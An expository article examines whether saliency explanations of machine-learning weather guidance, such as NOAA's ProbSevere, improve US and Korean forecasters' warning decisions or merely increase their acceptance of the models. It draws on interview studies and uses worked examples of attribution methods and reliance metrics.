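# Do saliency explanations improve weather forecasters' decisions, or only their acceptance of AI guidance?

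## What are saliency explanations, and where do forecasters meet them?

A saliency explanation shows which parts of a machine-learning model's input most influenced its prediction. In meteorology it may be an attribution heatmap, a coloured overlay on a radar or satellite image, or a ranked list of predictors such as wind shear and lightning rate. Developers produce these explanations because a neural network or a large collection of decision trees turns many numbers into one probability through arithmetic that nobody can follow by looking at it. McGovern, Lagerquist and colleagues (2019) note in *Making the Black Box More Transparent* that forecasters often criticise machine learning as a "black box" for this reason.

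Forecasters treat a model's output as guidance. *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (Cains, Wirz and colleagues, 2024) applies that word to any predictive model or other tool that a forecaster might use to decide on a forecast. Forecasters may follow guidance, adjust it or ignore it. People disagree about whether an explanation improves that choice or only makes forecasters more willing to follow the model.

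### One storm on one shift

Local offices of the US National Weather Service (NWS) issue warnings for severe thunderstorms and tornadoes. Forecasters have sole authority over these warnings (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024, *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use*). On a day with severe storms, an office brings in extra staff and may divide its area into sectors so that each radar operator can concentrate on a smaller region. In the routine set out in the NWS training document *I-SPIDA Warning Workflow* (2026), a forecaster identifies the hazards that the environment favours, scans the sector, prioritizes the storms, interrogates the most urgent one, decides whether to warn, and acts.

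Suppose a forecaster on such a shift is looking at a small rotating storm. Doppler radar measures motion towards and away from the radar site, so strong inbound winds right beside strong outbound winds indicate rotation. The forecaster averages the two peak speeds to get the rotational velocity. In the training document's example, peaks of 96 knots outbound and 49 knots inbound give about 73 knots. The forecaster's storm is much weaker, at 30 knots.

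Whether a 30-knot rotation justifies a tornado warning depends on the surrounding air. Forecasters assess that air using physics-based models, which solve equations for how the atmosphere moves and changes, and analyses that combine such models with observations. One common index, the significant tornado parameter, multiplies five terms for instability, wind shear and related conditions. For a 30-knot rotation, the National Weather Service advises that a warning may be unnecessary when the index is near 0, and it advises warning when the index reaches about 3. Because the terms are multiplied, an error in one can make the whole index zero. The agency cautions that this can happen if the analysis makes the lowest layer of air too stable.

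Forecasters also have machine-learning guidance such as ProbSevere, a system from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and the Cooperative Institute for Meteorological Satellite Studies (CIMSS) in Wisconsin. It outlines each storm on the forecaster's screen and estimates the probability of severe hail, severe wind and tornadoes in the next hour. It uses radar, satellite and lightning data along with output from a short-range physics-based model, and it updates every two minutes. CIMSS's *NOAA ProbSevere v3 file format description* (2025) includes a sample readout that gives one storm an 11% chance of any severe weather, 7% for wind, 2% for a tornado and 1% for hail. The readout also lists the storm's measurements, including 4 lightning flashes a minute and 43 knots of wind shear. According to the time stamps in the sample file, the system finished writing the file 84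 seconds after the time of the radar data.

If the small rotating storm has a readout like this one, the forecaster has to weigh a somewhat concerning radar picture against a probability of only 2%. CIMSS's *ProbSevere Quick Guide* (2025) lists as a limitation that shallow storms and storms with little lightning often receive low probabilities. A forecaster who remembers this may discount the 2%, while one who doesn't may be reassured by it. A storm spotter's report would help, if a spotter is nearby, but other storms in the sector need attention too. The National Weather Service's *How are Severe Thunderstorm and Tornado Warnings Issued?* calls speed the key to the process and adds that no single product serves for every warning decision. Forecasters told Cains and colleagues that they have more information than they have time to use, so they have to pick what to look at.

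Any explanation of the 2% would have to compete for a share of those minutes.

### The machine-learning guidance in use in 2026

ProbSevere is a storm-hazard classifier, a model that uses a description of a storm or its surroundings to estimate the probability of a particular hazard. NWS forecasters have used versions of it widely since 2016, according to *ProbSevere version 3*, and the third version became operational at NOAA in August 2025. Its four models are gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree is a flowchart of questions such as "is the flash rate above 10?", and boosting builds hundreds of them in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. Another classifier, LightningCast, uses satellite images to estimate the chance of lightning in the next hour. As of May 2026, according to CIMSS's *LightningCast v1 vs v2*, the first version was moving into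 NOAA operations and the second was in the Hazardous Weather Testbed, where forecasters try out experimental tools on real or replayed weather.

Learned global models, by contrast, forecast the whole atmosphere, which until recently only physics-based models could do well. During training, such a model learns to advance the state of the atmosphere from one analysis to the next, and in use it steps forward from its own predictions (Lang and Magnusson, *AIFS ENS becomes operational*). The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one called AIFS. The centre put the second version into operation on 12 May, together with an upgrade of its physics-based system (ECMWF, 2026). NOAA has three operational systems of this kind: the single-forecast AIGFS, the ensemble AIGEFS, and HGEFS, which combines machine-learning and physics-based forecasts. An NWS spokesperson told CBS News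 that the agency did not intend the new models to replace the traditional ones. In Britain, the Met Office still relies on a physics-based model for its operational forecasts and is developing a learned model, FastNet.

This distinction matters because every explanation method described below starts from a single output number. A classifier produces one, such as the tornado probability for a given storm. A global model predicts many variables at a great many points, then uses those predictions as input for the next time step, so someone must first choose which variable, place and hour to explain. The two types can also be chained. The University of Oklahoma's *AI-MLP (AI-Machine Learning Probabilities)*, a research product that its developers say nobody should use for decisions, feeds the output of learned global models into a severe-storm model. An explanation of the severe-storm model alone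 could show which forecast fields raised the storm probability, but not why the global models produced those fields.

Operational displays may not include saliency explanations. According to CIMSS, hovering the mouse over a storm in ProbSevere shows the probabilities and the predictor values. A forecaster can see that the storm has 4 lightning flashes a minute, but not whether this raised or lowered the tornado probability, or by how much. For saliency explanations in the strict sense, forecasters mostly have to look to research articles and prototype tools.

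### How a saliency explanation is made

The simplest method measures how much the output would change if one input changed slightly. This is the gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to that input. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it to make saliency maps for photographs, and McGovern and colleagues applied it to a neural network that predicts tornadoes from radar. Their network takes 12 radar variables on a 32-by-32 grid, or 12,288 values for each storm. For each value *x*, the method computes ∂*p*/∂*x*, where *p* is the tornado probability. A positive result means the probability would rise if that value rose. The results form a heatmap when plotted over the radar image. In their composite of the network's 100 best tornado forecasts, the probability rose with rotation in the storm and fell with stronger radar echoes behind it.

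McGovern and colleagues also point out that a model's sensitivity to a variable can differ from that variable's importance. If a storm rotates so violently that the network already gives it a probability near 100%, slightly more rotation can hardly raise that number. The gradient for rotation is therefore close to zero, even though rotation may be the main reason for the forecast. And since a gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the given storm, it is not a reliable guide to what the model would do with a very different one.

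Integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deals with the first difficulty by adding a point of comparison. The user chooses a baseline input *x′*, such as an all-black image, for which the model's output is close to zero. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input *x*, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies it by how far each input has moved:

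$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here *F* is the model, *i* labels the input, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual case. The attributions for all the inputs add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*), the difference between the two outputs. This property is called completeness.

A toy model with two inputs shows how the calculation works. Let *r* be rotation and *c* be instability, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the tornado probability be *F* = 0.2*r* + 0.6*rc*. Rotation raises the probability by itself and raises it more in unstable air, while instability has no effect without rotation. A storm with *r* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.5 has a probability of 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40.

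The plain gradients for this storm are 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.50 for rotation and 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for instability. A gradient display would colour them almost alike. For integrated gradients, take a baseline where both inputs are zero:

- Along the path the gradient for rotation is 0.2 + 0.3α, which averages 0.35. Multiplied by the distance of 0.8, it gives rotation an attribution of 0.28.
- The gradient for instability is 0.48α, which averages 0.24. Multiplied by 0.5, it gives instability 0.12.

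The two add up to 0.40, as completeness requires, and rotation now has more than twice the weight of instability.

But the result depends on the baseline. Suppose the baseline is a storm with the same instability but no rotation, so that *r* = 0 and *c* = 0.5. The model's output at this baseline is also zero. Instability does not change along the path, so its attribution is 0, and rotation gets the full 0.40. Both calculations are correct. The first compares the storm with calm, stable air, and the second compares it with a non-rotating storm in the same air. A forecaster who sees only the finished display cannot tell which baseline the developer used. An empty screen is a fairly natural baseline for radar, but a temperature map has no obvious equivalent.

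Models like ProbSevere take a table of storm measurements as input, so a list of predictor contributions suits them better than a heatmap. SHAP, the most prominent method, adds the predictors one at a time in different orders and credits each with its average effect on the output, usually relative to the model's average prediction. In the toy model, with zero as the reference, rotation adds 0.16 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, so its average is again 0.28. Tree interpreter, which works only on decision trees, follows one case down each tree and credits each change in the tree's running prediction to the predictor tested at that branch.

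### Explaining one forecast or the whole model

All of these methods can produce local explanations, which concern one forecast for one storm. Global explanations describe what a model relies on across many cases. A common global method is permutation importance, in which the developer shuffles one predictor's values among all the cases in a data set and measures how much worse the predictions become. When McGovern and colleagues did this with a model for winter precipitation type, surface wet-bulb temperature (the temperature that air reaches when water evaporates into it) ranked first, which makes sense because the model must tell rain from freezing rain. It ranked fifth under a second global method, which scores how well each predictor splits the training data.

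Developers can also combine explanations of individual predictions to show how a model behaves overall. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning for Weather and Climate Prediction* (2024) describes a project that used SHAP in this way to find the thresholds at which each predictor begins to affect a severe-weather forecast.

Forecasters could study a global explanation in training, but it may not help much with the storm they are forecasting. For example, lightning rate might rank low in importance across thousands of storms but still be what kept the tornado probability low for this one, and only a local explanation could show that. *Site-specific Deterministic Temperature and Humidity Forecasts with Explainable and Reliable Machine Learning* (2024) describes local explanations as still rare in weather forecasting, with most studies presenting only accuracy scores.

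### Two claims about what explanations do

Supporters of explanations expect them to help forecasters judge when to trust a model. McGovern and colleagues write that interpretation methods can help users gain trust in a model and identify its shortcomings and the situations that suit it. *From Black Box to Insight* (2025), on preparing for extreme events, credits SHAP and similar tools with building trust and supporting informed planning. In the case of the small rotating storm, the display might list the low flash rate as the main reason for the 2% tornado probability. A forecaster who knows that ProbSevere tends to give low probabilities to storms with little lightning would then disregard the number and go back to the radar. With a different storm, the list might show that the model had responded to the same features that worried the forecaster, who would then have better reason to rely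 on it. This would be selective reliance, which means following the model more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

The rival claim is that explanations mainly persuade. A saliency method produces a map or a list for every forecast, including the bad ones, and the explanation for a bad forecast can look sensible. For example, weak lightning and modest instability are sound meteorological reasons to doubt a tornado. A busy forecaster who sees them listed beside the 2% may feel that somebody has already checked the number, and may move on to the next storm without issuing a warning. On this view, the explanation makes the forecaster more confident without adding any information about whether the model is right this time. This can happen even when an explanation has perfect fidelity, meaning that it reflects exactly what the model computed, because the forecaster still has to work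 out whether the model's answer is good.

The disagreement is largely about whether forecasters know about the limitation and have time to recall it. For those who do, the low flash rate is a warning sign, but for others it is a reason to believe the 2%. Both claims are consistent with forecasters following a model more often once they see explanations, so a rise in acceptance alone cannot show which is right.

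## What do forecasters want an explanation to tell them?

An explanation of the 2% tornado probability would help a forecaster who already knew that ProbSevere tends to underrate storms with little lightning. Forecasters rank knowledge of such tendencies high among the things they want. Cains and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 16 forecasters, each from a different National Weather Service office, between October 2021 and May 2022. The forecasters had worked for the agency for between one and 29 years.

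Before the interview, each forecaster recalled a recent severe-weather event that had been hard to forecast. With that event in mind, they rated 20 attributes of guidance as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. They gave separate ratings for getting to know new guidance and for using it in operations. One of the 20 attributes was a saliency explanation, such as a ranking of input variables or attribution heatmaps, showing what information the guidance treated as the most important.

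At least eight of the 16 forecasters rated these seven attributes essential in both settings:

- comparing the guidance with observations
- knowing its failure modes
- knowing how it verifies, meaning how its past forecasts scored against what happened
- knowing how its verification compares with that of other guidance
- being able to interact with it
- sampling the product to see the inputs behind an output
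- knowing what the input variables are.

Four more reached that level only for training: knowing why the guidance works or fails, knowing how it derives its output, knowing what data the developers trained it on, and examining its predictions for past cases. Two reached it only for operations: comparing the guidance with similar guidance for the same time, and seeing how its forecasts evolve.

The items on attribution heatmaps and on how each input is weighted or affects the outcome are not among these 13. Many forecasters may still have considered heatmaps useful, and in a group of 16 a few different answers could have changed the list. They also rated heatmaps without having one in front of them. At least half thought it essential to see the inputs behind an output, even on shift, but the model's ranking of those inputs did not get that much support. ProbSevere's display already offers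 the inputs but not the ranking.

### Before the season, not during the storm

In the interviews, forecasters wanted some information only in training because they had no time to study it during severe weather. One wanted preseason training to cover how the storm probabilities were derived, but did not want to look this up on the day of a severe event. Another believed strongly that a scientist should understand as much as possible, but "obviously not in a warning scenario". A third sometimes wished to know more about what went into a product, but had no time for it during high-impact events.

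The forecasters disagreed about how much they needed to understand a model. One called it essential to know how a model works. Another wanted to know its strengths and limitations, but not necessarily how it was derived. A third said operational forecasters did not need to know what was in a model if it performed well. A fourth wanted to know at first what went into a model, but once they trusted it, they only needed to know whether it was very sensitive to something such as dewpoint, a measure of moisture.

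Forecasters are mostly asking for global explanations. They have the least time to read a local explanation of a storm while it is developing, but local explanations could still be useful indirectly. If the combined local explanations of many past storms showed that a model was very sensitive to dewpoint, forecasters could learn that in training and remember it on shift.

Knowing the inputs can also lead a forecaster to check less. One of the 16 said that if they knew a product combined wind shear and instability, they would not need to look at all the other parameters. This would save time and avoid counting the same evidence twice, but the forecaster might not notice if the product had combined the parameters badly.

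### Checking guidance against a conceptual model

For most of the interview, each forecaster reviewed one of two experimental models that were new to them. Nine saw a convolutional neural network, a type of network suited to images. It estimates the probability that a storm will be a supercell (a storm with a lasting, rotating updraft), part of a line of storms, or disorganised. The other seven saw a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees to estimate the probability of hail at least 2.5 cm across. Both models forecast up to 36 hours ahead. The forecasters thought aloud as they read.

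Several forecasters began by comparing the guidance with their conceptual models of severe storms. One looked at the high probabilities for a line of storms from Alabama to Louisiana, considered whether a supercell might be embedded in it, and judged this arrangement fairly common. Another rated the guidance 8 out of 10 for trustworthiness because the storms evolved as expected, but added that guidance that did not match expectations would not necessarily be wrong.

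A third forecaster noticed a supercell behind the leading line of storms, where they would not generally expect one. They wanted to know the inputs so they could check each one, starting with updraft helicity, which measures rotation in the updrafts of the physics-based forecast. Cains and colleagues think explainable AI could help here by showing which variables raised the supercell probability. This situation suits a saliency explanation better than any other in the interviews, because the forecaster had a specific question and already suspected one variable. If the display highlighted updraft helicity, they could open that field and decide whether they believed it.

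An explanation is less useful when guidance agrees with the forecaster's conceptual model, because the forecaster already accepts the output and a sensible-looking list of predictors would mostly add confidence. Guidance is most valuable when it disagrees with the forecaster and is right. A forecaster who accepted it only when it matched their expectations would learn little from it, but accepting every disagreement would mean following its mistakes. Cains and colleagues suggest that future studies examine what forecasters do when the explained workings of an AI model conflict with their physical understanding.

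### Learning a model through repeated use

These forecasters wanted to try new guidance repeatedly before trusting it. One said they did not necessarily believe a model until they had tried it a few times themselves, however well it had worked in somebody else's study. Another said that using new guidance once or twice would not increase their trust, and that they would need to see it work in multiple cases.

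Through repeated use, forecasters learn how a model performs in their own area and how to correct for its usual errors. One had a favourite model whose weaknesses they knew and could adjust for. Another said experienced forecasters build up a mental "catalog or library" of which model is likely to do better in which weather pattern. Some did part of this work away from live events. One forecaster's office sometimes reviewed an event to see whether a new tool would have helped, and another forecaster ran small case studies of summer storms.

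Cains and colleagues divide the process into three overlapping phases. Forecasters first see the guidance and form an impression. Then they investigate it outside their forecasting duties, looking at verification, failure modes and past cases. Finally, they watch how it performs in real situations and perhaps begin to use it.

A saliency explanation could be useful in the second phase, when a forecaster has time to ask why a model missed a particular storm. It could not replace the library, though. It might show that low lightning activity lowered one storm's tornado probability, but to decide when to follow the model, a forecaster needs to know how often such storms went on to produce tornadoes.

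### Why almost all information raised trust

After reading one introductory slide, the forecasters rated the guidance on a scale from 0 (cannot be trusted at all) to 10 (completely trustworthy). The ratings ranged from 2 to 8. Three of the forecasters who reviewed the hail model gave no rating because they felt they knew too little. Each forecaster then read six more pieces of information and sorted them by whether each increased, decreased or did not affect their trust.

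| Information | Increased trust | No impact | Decreased trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling technique | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Training of the model | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Verification | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Developers | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Interactive output (storm mode only) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Input variables (hail only) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Use with a second weather model (storm mode only) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Comparison with official hail forecast (hail only) | 4 | 3 | 0 |

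Of these 94 judgements, 71 were increases and only 3 were decreases. The final ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9, and most forecasters gave at least a 7.

The result shows that background information can make forecasters rate unfamiliar guidance as more trustworthy, but not that the higher ratings were better judgements. Nobody reviewed a deliberately poor model, so we can't tell whether the same kinds of information would have lowered trust in one. No comparison group simply spent longer with the guidance, and the model developers supplied the material. The forecasters also issued no forecasts, so the ratings don't measure how often they would have followed the models or whether they would have been right to.

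Information about the developers raised 11 forecasters' trust, partly because they knew the institutions and partly because the teams included people with operational experience. Such information is reasonable evidence that a tool generally works well, but it doesn't help a forecaster decide whether today's hail probability is too low.

One piece of information did give forecasters an obvious reason for caution, and their responses to it were the most mixed. The storm-mode network was trained on output from one physics-based model, WRF, and a slide showed it running on output from another, HRRR. Two forecasters trusted the network less for this reason, three were unmoved, and four trusted it more, in some cases because the predicted storms made sense given the HRRR forecast. So at least some forecasters respond to a warning sign, but they can also interpret the same fact in opposite ways.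 Several were reassured that people had labelled the training images by hand, while others saw this as a source of uncertainty because forecasters often disagree about how to classify a storm.

Forecasters who raised their ratings were still not ready to adopt the guidance. One whose final rating was 8 would not trust it completely, because machine learning can produce spurious results and the forecaster had looked at only two cases. Another, whose final rating was 6, wanted to see more events, including one with real radar data for comparison.

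### Performance first, then a look inside

Wirz and colleagues combined these 16 interviews with 13 more about a model for coastal fog to study what forecasters think of machine learning in general. Because the two studies share more than half their participants, agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

Several of the 29 forecasters cared little about how developers had built a product. They wanted to know how well it verified and whether it helped with a difficult part of the job. The interviewers had not told 12 of the forecasters that the guidance under review used machine learning. When they found out, none said that it lowered their opinion, and some became more enthusiastic. One admitted that they would probably assume a machine-learning product was better, though this "wouldn't be the right way to think about it". If the label alone can raise forecasters' opinion of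 a product, a colourful heatmap could plausibly do so too.

One forecaster thought forecasters would struggle to trust a black box even after seeing good verification scores, and wanted to see the ingredients and what the AI was picking up on, "a bit of a peek under the hood". As a comparison, they cited the National Blend of Models, an existing product that combines many forecasts, which people had trusted more once they could see what went into it. This comes close to asking for a saliency explanation. But the forecaster judged success by trust, and the example is evidence only that trust rose.

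Other forecasters worried that a model would miss extreme events because its training data contained few of them. One said that people might come to trust a tool in one setting and then use it in another, where it could "totally fall apart" because no laws of physics constrain it. This forecaster wanted to know what the developers had trained the model on, and where. A heatmap would not show whether the training data included anything similar to the current storm.

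Several forecasters also mistakenly expected machine-learning guidance to keep learning from its own errors. Developers usually train a model once and may retrain it from time to time. A forecaster who expects a weakness to correct itself may stop allowing for it. A heatmap would not correct that belief, and a short training course would address it better than any display used on shift.

Harrison, McGovern and colleagues found few differences between how forecasters and researchers evaluated machine-learning products and how they evaluated other guidance. Their paper, *An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology*, surveyed participants at the Hazardous Weather Testbed in 2021 to examine whether forecasters hesitate to use machine learning because they cannot see how it works, as developers often assume. Forecasters, researchers and academics differed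 more over what makes a new product succeed in operations.

Harrison and colleagues emphasise the need for explainable product behaviour and comprehensive training. This supports explanations, but not saliency in particular. If forecasters judge machine learning much as they judge other guidance, they will want the same things from it, and making the model less opaque will not by itself overcome their hesitation. The survey also recorded only what people said about products, not how they used them.

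### Explaining a forecast to someone else

AI researchers call a model explainable to the degree that people can understand it using methods applied after training, such as displays of important predictors. Forecasters often mean something more social. McGovern, Chase and colleagues asked National Weather Service forecasters what "explainable" might mean for AI guidance, and present their answers in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence for Environmental Science (TAI4ES) Summer School*.

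One forecaster thought first of explaining the model's output to another forecaster or to the lead forecaster on the shift. They then imagined an outside partner asking why the office was worried about severe weather, and wondered whether they could explain what the model showed in plain language and get the partner "to buy into" the message. Another forecaster said that guidance would ideally be easy for all outside partners to understand, including emergency managers and the media.

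Other forecasters wanted developers to explain the model's strengths and limitations in terms forecasters already use, rather than give them a theoretical account or a 100-page manual. When interviewers asked about the term "interpretable", forecasters mostly described a display that they could read quickly and use to step through time and compare earlier runs.

*Forecaster Perceptions of Trustworthiness, Explainability, and Interpretability* (Cains, Wirz and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in preliminary results from more than 25 interviews. Forecasters focused on personal experience, the user interface and communication with colleagues and partners, while the AI literature focused on technical matters such as performance and how the model works.

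Some saliency explanations would meet the forecasters' standard much better than others. If a list of factors puts low lightning first, a forecaster can say, "The model gives this storm a low tornado probability mainly because there is little lightning." A heatmap of 12 radar variables over a grid would be much harder to explain to an emergency manager over the phone.

But a reason that is easy to pass on may still be a bad one. The forecaster who spoke of buy-in was describing how an explanation helps forecasters persuade a partner to accept the forecast. That is a proper part of the job when the forecast is right, but a clear and plausible explanation of a wrong forecast could spread the error to the people who rely on the office.

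### Three requests from Korea

The American interviews covered explanations in general terms, whereas developers in South Korea asked what an explanation of one particular model should contain. *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes their work on a neural network that uses an hour of radar images to predict no rain, light rain or heavy rain for each of the next six hours. They held 16 online meetings with the National Institute of Meteorological Sciences, which had built the network, and three consultations with outside experts. The meetings were with a research institute, not a forecast office, so the requirements may partly reflect what researchers think forecasters need.

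The forecasters' first requirement was to know how the model performed in different rainfall situations. Knowing its systematic biases for each type of rain would let them decide whether to use it. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to sort each case into one of five types, including monsoon fronts and isolated thunderstorms, and displayed the model's past scores for that type. In one-hour forecasts, the model did best with inland extratropical cyclones, which are large low-pressure systems, but this finding is tentative because it rests on only 24 samples from 2020. The display is similar to the mental library that American forecasters described, and it does not depend on saliency.

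The second request was for the reasoning behind a prediction. Over six hours, changes in rainfall depend largely on how convective cells (individual areas of rising air and rain) move, grow and die away. Forecasters especially wanted to identify precursors, the places where new convection was most likely to develop, so that they could monitor those areas more closely. Kim and colleagues used attribution heatmaps to meet this request.

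A heatmap only partly answers the forecasters' questions, because it describes the model and they were asking about the atmosphere. The network's only inputs are radar data, location and date. Radar shows rain that has already formed, not the heat and moisture that will produce the next storm, so even a perfectly faithful heatmap could not point to those precursors. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the heatmaps could highlight little more than the horizontal movement of cells.

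The third was local confidence, meaning how reliable the prediction was at each point on the map. For predictions six hours ahead, the network's raw confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 32 percentage points. Kim and colleagues reduced this gap to 0.3 points by adjusting the confidence values without changing the predicted rain categories, but a gap of about 17 points remained for predictions four hours ahead.

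Only one of the three requests, the one for reasoning, led the developers to a saliency method. The other two concern when and where the model is likely to be wrong, which the American forecasters also wanted to know when they asked for failure modes and verification.

### What forecasters say and what they do

All of this evidence comes from what forecasters said they wanted. Cains and colleagues found no obvious inconsistency between the survey answers and what forecasters said while reviewing the models, but both came from the same people in the same study, and neither was collected during real forecasting. The researchers recommend comparing the answers with behaviour in real training sessions and operations, because people often act differently from how they intend. Wirz and colleagues add that some forecasters may not have wanted to voice opposition in front of researchers, and that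 the most sceptical may have declined to take part.

A few forecasters described using machine-learning guidance. One had tried some at the Hazardous Weather Testbed and liked it after seeing it improve on the version then in use. Another had started using Colorado State University's severe-weather forecasts to decide which area to concentrate on. Neither said that an explanation of the model's reasoning was what attracted them. These accounts are recollections rather than observations, but they fit the view that forecasters adopt tools mainly because the tools work.

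In the Korean discussions, forecasters asked to see the model's reasoning. But four forecasters who tried a prototype found the reasoning display hard to understand and thought they were unlikely to use it in practice. The comparison between request and reaction is direct, but very small in scale.

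## How can better decisions be told apart from greater acceptance?

To find out whether explanations improve forecasters' decisions, researchers have to compare decisions made with and without an explanation, separately for cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong.

### Two acceptance rates

Consider a yes-or-no call, such as whether a storm will produce severe hail. Let *q* be the share of cases in which the model is right. Let *a* be the forecaster's acceptance rate when the model is right, and *b* the acceptance rate when it is wrong. Someone who rejects a "yes" has to say "no", so rejecting a wrong call gives the right one and rejecting a right call gives the wrong one. The forecaster's accuracy is therefore

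$$\text{accuracy} = qa + (1-q)(1-b)$$

Here *qa* is the share of calls that are right and that the forecaster accepts, and (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*) is the share that are wrong and that the forecaster rejects. Overreliance is *b*, underreliance is 1 − *a*, and *a* − *b* measures selective reliance.

Suppose the model is right in 80 cases out of 100. Without explanations, the forecaster accepts 80% of its right calls and 60% of its wrong ones, and so gets 64 + 8 = 72 cases right. With explanations, the forecaster accepts 90% and 70%, and gets 72 + 6 = 78 cases right. Accuracy rises by six points because the forecaster accepts more of the model's calls, both right and wrong, while the difference between the two acceptance rates, *a* − *b*, stays at 0.2.

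In weather where the model is right in only 30 cases out of 100, the same shift lowers accuracy from 52% to 48%. Whenever *a* and *b* rise by the same amount, accuracy changes by that amount times 2*q* − 1, so it rises if the model is right more than half the time and falls if it is right less often. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) derives the same slope for people who cannot tell right advice from wrong, and shows that they can never be expected to beat the AI. The forecaster in the example has some ability to tell the difference, but still scores 72% before the shift and 78% after it, while accepting every call would have scored 80%.

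Despite the higher average, the forecaster caught only six of the model's 20 wrong calls afterwards, down from eight before. Those 20 are the only cases in which a forecaster can improve on the model.

Now imagine a different explanation that helps the forecaster spot the model's errors. It leaves *a* at 0.8 but cuts *b* to 0.3.

| | *a* | *b* | *a* − *b* | Calls accepted (*q* = 0.8) | Accuracy (*q* = 0.8) | Accuracy (*q* = 0.3) |
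|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 76% | 72% | 52% |
| Explanation that raises acceptance | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 86% | 78% | 48% |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 70% | 78% | 73% |

The two explanations would look equally good in a study that reported only accuracy and tested only weather the model handles well, and the worse one would look better in a study that reported only acceptance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) similarly notes that people who follow every suggestion from an accurate system may score well while merely complying. The difference *a* − *b* isn't enough by itself either, because it is zero both for someone who accepts everything and for someone who rejects everything. A study needs to report *a*, *b* and *q*.

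Forecasters can also agree with a model without relying on it, because they would have reached the same answer anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance can't be inferred when a person's first decision already matched the advice. One remedy is to record a decision before showing the model's answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses these first decisions to measure how often people who were initially wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who were initially right kept their answer despite wrong advice.

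But asking for a first decision changes the task. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may anchor on their initial guess, and that many real decisions don't include this step. A forecaster whose radar screen already shows ProbSevere's outlines may never judge the storm without them. Researchers can instead assign forecasters to different displays at random. Some forecasters will still agree with the model by coincidence, but this should happen about equally often in every group, so it cannot explain a difference in *a* or *b*.

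### Measuring changes to a probability

Often a forecaster neither accepts nor rejects a number but moves part of the way towards it. Psychologists measure that movement as the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

Say a forecaster puts the chance of severe hail at 20%, sees guidance of 60%, and settles on 40%. The weight of advice is 20/40, or 0.5. If an explanation persuades the forecaster to settle on 50% instead, the weight rises to 0.75.

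That measures acceptance, regardless of whether hail fell. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If hail falls, the 40% forecast scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 and the 50% forecast scores 0.25. If no hail falls, they score 0.16 and 0.25.

The value of the explanation depends on how many of ten such storms produce hail. If six do, as the guidance implies, raising the forecast from 40% to 50% improves the average score from 0.28 to 0.25. If only two do, the same change worsens it from 0.20 to 0.25. The weight of advice is 0.75 in both cases.

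Weight of advice is also undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and erratic when the two are close. A forecaster who starts at 58%, receives advice of 60% and ends at 62% has a weight of 2. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) reports that perhaps less than 5% of values fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

People also give more weight to advice when its source is described favourably. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 data sets with more than 17,000 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. If a heatmap works like a flattering description, it will lead forecasters to give more weight to AI guidance regardless of what the heatmap shows.

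### Why ratings of trust can't settle it

Schoeffer and colleagues stress the difference between trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is behaviour. Time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence can make forecasters' reliance differ from their trust. A forecaster may follow guidance they distrust because three other storms need attention, or overrule guidance they trust because they feel sure of their own judgement. Asking forecasters whether an explanation helped would be much easier than measuring its effect on their decisions, but their answers may not reflect how they use the guidance.

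Higher ratings can also accompany both good and bad outcomes. In an experiment in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), participants rated how related they felt to the AI, on a scale that included questions about trust. Higher ratings correlated weakly with both greater accuracy (0.26) and greater overreliance (0.22), so a researcher could not have told from the ratings alone whether participants were more accurate or relying too much on the AI.

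Forecasters' confidence is informative only if they are more confident when they are right. Researchers can check this by asking forecasters to state their confidence as a probability and scoring it against the outcome, but a general statement of feeling more confident is no use for this. Forecasters also usually rate an explanation's usefulness before they know what happened. If an explanation wrongly reassured them about a 2% tornado probability, they would probably call it useful until they saw reports of tornado damage.

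### Rare events

Tornadoes make this harder to measure, because a forecaster can be right nearly all the time by never predicting one. In 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in tornado forecasting. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools them into 2,803 forecasts, of which 96.6% were correct. Two months after Finley's paper, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always predicting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

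The high percentage came from the 2,680 occasions when Finley predicted no tornado and none occurred. He predicted 28 of the 51 cases with tornadoes, missed 23, and raised 72 false alarms. Gilbert proposed leaving out the easy cases and dividing the correct tornado forecasts by all the cases in which a tornado was either forecast or observed, which gives 28/123, or 0.23. A forecaster who never predicts a tornado scores zero on this ratio.

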